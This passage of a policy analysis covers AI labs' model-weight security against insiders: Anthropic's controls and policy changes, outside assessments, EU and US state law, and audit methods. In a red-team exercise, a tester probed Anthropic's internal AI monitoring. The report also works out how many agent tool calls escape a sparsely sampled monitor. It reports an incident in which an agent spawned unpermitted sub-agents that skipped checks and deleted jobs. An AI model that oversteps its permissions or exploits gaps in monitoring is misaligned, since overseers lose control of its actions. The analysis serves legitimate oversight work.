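| Google DeepMind | Reported by Google for its foundational services, but not specifically for weights | Recommendation: SL2 to SL4, depending on the model | Described in 2025: a team that supervises permissions | Reported: outside groups test models before release, which is different from testing weight security |
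| Meta | Not in its 2025 framework | Commitment: a small number of experts at the highest risk level | Not in its 2025 framework | Outside experts help identify threats |
| xAI | Not in its 2025 framework | Claim: secure against motivated non-state thieves | Not described in detail in its 2025 framework | No schedule for security tests in its 2025 framework |

A developer may have a control that the table doesn't show, because companies have good reasons to keep some defences private. But xAI's claim is hard to check, since xAI promises a result without listing the controls that should produce it. Meta's condition that protection be commercially practicable could excuse the company from the most expensive measures.

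### Anthropic's controls since 2024

Readers can compare Anthropic's published plans with its later reports. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company planned in October 2024 to remove standing high-privilege access to model weights and require several people to approve temporary access. It also planned to set up an insider-threat programme, place fake weights as traps and have outside testers simulate an insider attack.

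Anthropic had some of these controls in place by May 2025, when it introduced AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its set of protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described more than 100 new security controls. Staff now worked under the two-party approval and time limits Anthropic had planned in 2023, and they needed a physical security key to request access.

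Anthropic called its caps on outgoing data preliminary and expected that they would eventually be low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. About 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the 5% minimum it had anticipated. It required partners that ran its models to have equivalent protections, including controls on insiders and approval for access.

The same document listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as future work but gave no count of them. That count matters more than the number of controls, because one unnoticed exemption on weight storage can make many controls ineffective.

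In February 2026, Anthropic listed ten notable controls for weights, and the August report lists the same ten. Most of them mainly protect against outsiders. For example, only approved laptops can connect to the systems that hold weights, and those systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. These controls help if a thief steals a password, but an administrator already has an approved laptop and works from an approved location. Four of the ten directly restrict someone who has authorized access:

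- caps on outgoing data
- approval by a second employee
- rules that prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the protected area
- central monitoring

In its current roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete "a strong majority" of an unpublished list of security improvements by July 2027. In October 2026, the company added goals for physical data centre security and for the security of the underlying computing platform, because it is building more data centres of its own. It aims to reach the state of central logging it calls "eyes on everything" by January 2027.

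In May 2026, Anthropic moved one roadmap deadline from that month to September and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had tested prototypes and planned to start running models for inference (answering requests) in isolated environments soon, which is a narrower aim than isolating its training clusters.

Anthropic's February list of possible projects included two that would have addressed insiders directly. One was a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles, and the other was a trial in which even researchers would use models only through interfaces, without direct access to the weights. Anthropic chose two other projects, and neither of these is among its current public goals, though the unpublished list may include them.

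### Insiders outside the standard

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing its first model under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that the standard had to protect against. Previously, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders, including those working alone.

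In this policy, a "sophisticated" insider is anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access to them, regardless of skill. This includes an engineer who can request four hours with a checkpoint but has no idea how to hide a theft, while an expert hacker working as an accountant without such access is a basic insider.

The exclusion therefore covers the people who use the two-party approval system. Anthropic still applies the system to them, but it can meet ASL-3 without showing that the system would stop them.

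Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes its original reason for the change. The main danger that motivated ASL-3 was that large numbers of people might use a model without its safeguards to make weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a widely shared way to bypass the safeguards than through theft. It also thought the number of employees capable of stealing a model was too small to affect the risk much.

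This argument works if the thief keeps the model or sells it to one buyer. It is much weaker if the thief publishes the weights, as happened with LLaMA, because one employee could then give everyone an unguarded copy.

Critics focused on the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models. These companies' technicians have access to the machines, and their executives can give the technicians orders. If the executives count as sophisticated insiders, the standard does not cover theft by the leaders of companies that also develop rival models. If they do not, Anthropic was claiming strong protection against people who control the buildings and hardware. One critic thought the first reading implied that Anthropic would not treat it as a security incident if a cloud company's chief executive took the weights.

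An Anthropic employee replied that an attack outside the standard could still be a security incident. He also thought the standard did cover partners' staff who could physically reach the machines but were not authorized to access the weights, and that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He said this was his impression and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls.

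The reply is convincing about incidents, since a company can object to a theft that its standard doesn't cover. The claim about technicians needs more evidence. The SL5 task force found that AI chips still lacked protection against physical attacks in March 2026, so Anthropic depends heavily on guards, locks and divided duties that its partners manage.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but its risk report that month still excluded sophisticated insiders, for a different reason. In 2025, Anthropic had argued that the danger did not warrant protection against them. In February 2026, it said such protection required investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The August report kept the exclusion and added that no leading developer, including Anthropic, could protect against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states, according to rud.is.

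Version 3.4 recommends much stricter controls for models that can automate AI research. These controls should prevent even malicious insiders with the most access from gaining a significant ability to cause a catastrophe, and they should apply to contractors, the most privileged engineers and the chief executive. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

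### What outsiders have measured

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them.

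The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. The study rated published documents across many kinds of risk, so a low score shows that the documents give outsiders little basis for confidence, but not that the company's weights are easy to steal.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed Anthropic's risk reports and roadmap because they increase transparency, but noted that both still rely largely on self-reporting.

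A staff member from METR, an outside organization, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use. According to rud.is, the tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. Anthropic withheld details of the remaining ways to disable monitoring.

According to the August report, one monitor examines 25% of the higher-impact actions taken by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. If the monitor selects each call independently, an agent in the second group could make about 350 calls before the chance that at least one had been checked reached 50%.

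rud.is reports that an Anthropic employee whose AI use went unlogged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents without permission checks. Anthropic discovered this after one of them deleted a large number of jobs. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. However, thezvi quotes the company as saying its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees" or all use of those clusters.

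These figures and incidents concern AI agents more than human thieves. They still matter for insider security because Anthropic plans to search for misconduct by both, and that search can cover only recorded actions.

### A pause and a delay

Anthropic has also paused training for a month to strengthen weight security, and it delayed a release by six weeks in November 2026. The pause is better evidence of the company's priorities than a roadmap goal, because idle processors and late products cost money, but it doesn't show how much safer the weights became. To judge that, an outsider would have to compare who could reach the weights before and after the pause, and test whether the new controls worked.

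### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. They can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

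The code is more specific about insiders than the American state laws. A developer must say which attackers its security should stop, and these must include insiders. The developer should run background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or might reasonably gain that ability. The checks also cover people who manage access controls, such as identity administrators.

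The code also calls for encrypted storage, staff training on insider threats, and a register of every device and location that holds the weights. Developers may use other measures if they meet the same goals. Unlike Anthropic, the code does not distinguish between basic and sophisticated insiders, so a company that excludes everyone who can request access from the threats it defends against may struggle to show it meets the code's goal.

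California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The framework must also describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The law doesn't set a minimum security level or require an outside audit. A developer can redact details for security reasons but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years.

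SB 53 also lets the state attorney general seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. If the framework requires two-party approval for every full copy of the model weights, a secret exemption could break the law. The penalty gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Faster reports would help investigators preserve logs, but stolen weights could spread widely even within 72 hours.

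The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its value for weight security will depend on whether auditors may examine live permissions and logs, or only written policies.

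### What an auditor could check

Anthropic has several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which an outside accountant tests whether a company's controls operated over a set period. The company helps decide which systems and controls the review covers, so a clean result doesn't necessarily mean the controls would stop one administrator from copying a model.

Anthropic's policy provides for two other kinds of review. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, such as publishing risk reports on time, but not whether the results are safe. A more thorough outside review of a risk report is mandatory only if the report covers models that can automate AI research and its public version omits information that outsiders need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review at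 other times.

The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. The reviewers must also have incentives to be candid. They see the report without its security redactions and can publish their criticisms, provided they don't disclose confidential information. Anthropic has also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, with deeper access than outside reviewers usually get.

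An auditor can check the controls around model weights without having a copy of the weights. She can work on the developer's premises, using machines the developer provides, and publish results that wouldn't help anyone steal the weights.

| Claim | What the auditor could check privately | What she could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read the weights alone | Current permissions, including who can change them | The number of people who still can, and the number of exemptions |
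| A second person approves every access | Every access record against the signed approvals | The number of accesses without a valid approval |
| A cap limits outgoing data | An attempt to send dummy data faster than the cap allows | Whether the cap held, and how long a copy of a tenth of the weights would take |
| Nobody has altered the log | The log against fingerprints that the auditor received each day | The number of days that did not match |

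The daily fingerprints would show whether an administrator later deleted any records, without revealing what is in the log. To check whether the system records every access, the auditor should also make several test requests and look for them in the log.

A small sample of access records is not enough to reliably catch rare violations. Suppose staff opened model weights 10,400 times in a year, and ten of those accesses had no valid approval. An auditor who picks 300 records at random has only about a 25% chance of finding even one of the ten. If she finds none, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of accesses, or roughly 100, were unapproved. Software can compare all 10,400 records with the approvals in minutes, so the auditor should use it for that and spend her own time investigating the unusual ones.

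Some findings should stay private, at least for a while. The auditor should not name the machine whose lock is broken or publish the thresholds that trigger alerts. She can report, for example, that she found three serious weaknesses and that the developer has fixed two, then describe all three after it has fixed the last one. If the developer misses a repair deadline, the auditor should tell the board and the regulator, and publicly report that the repair is late.
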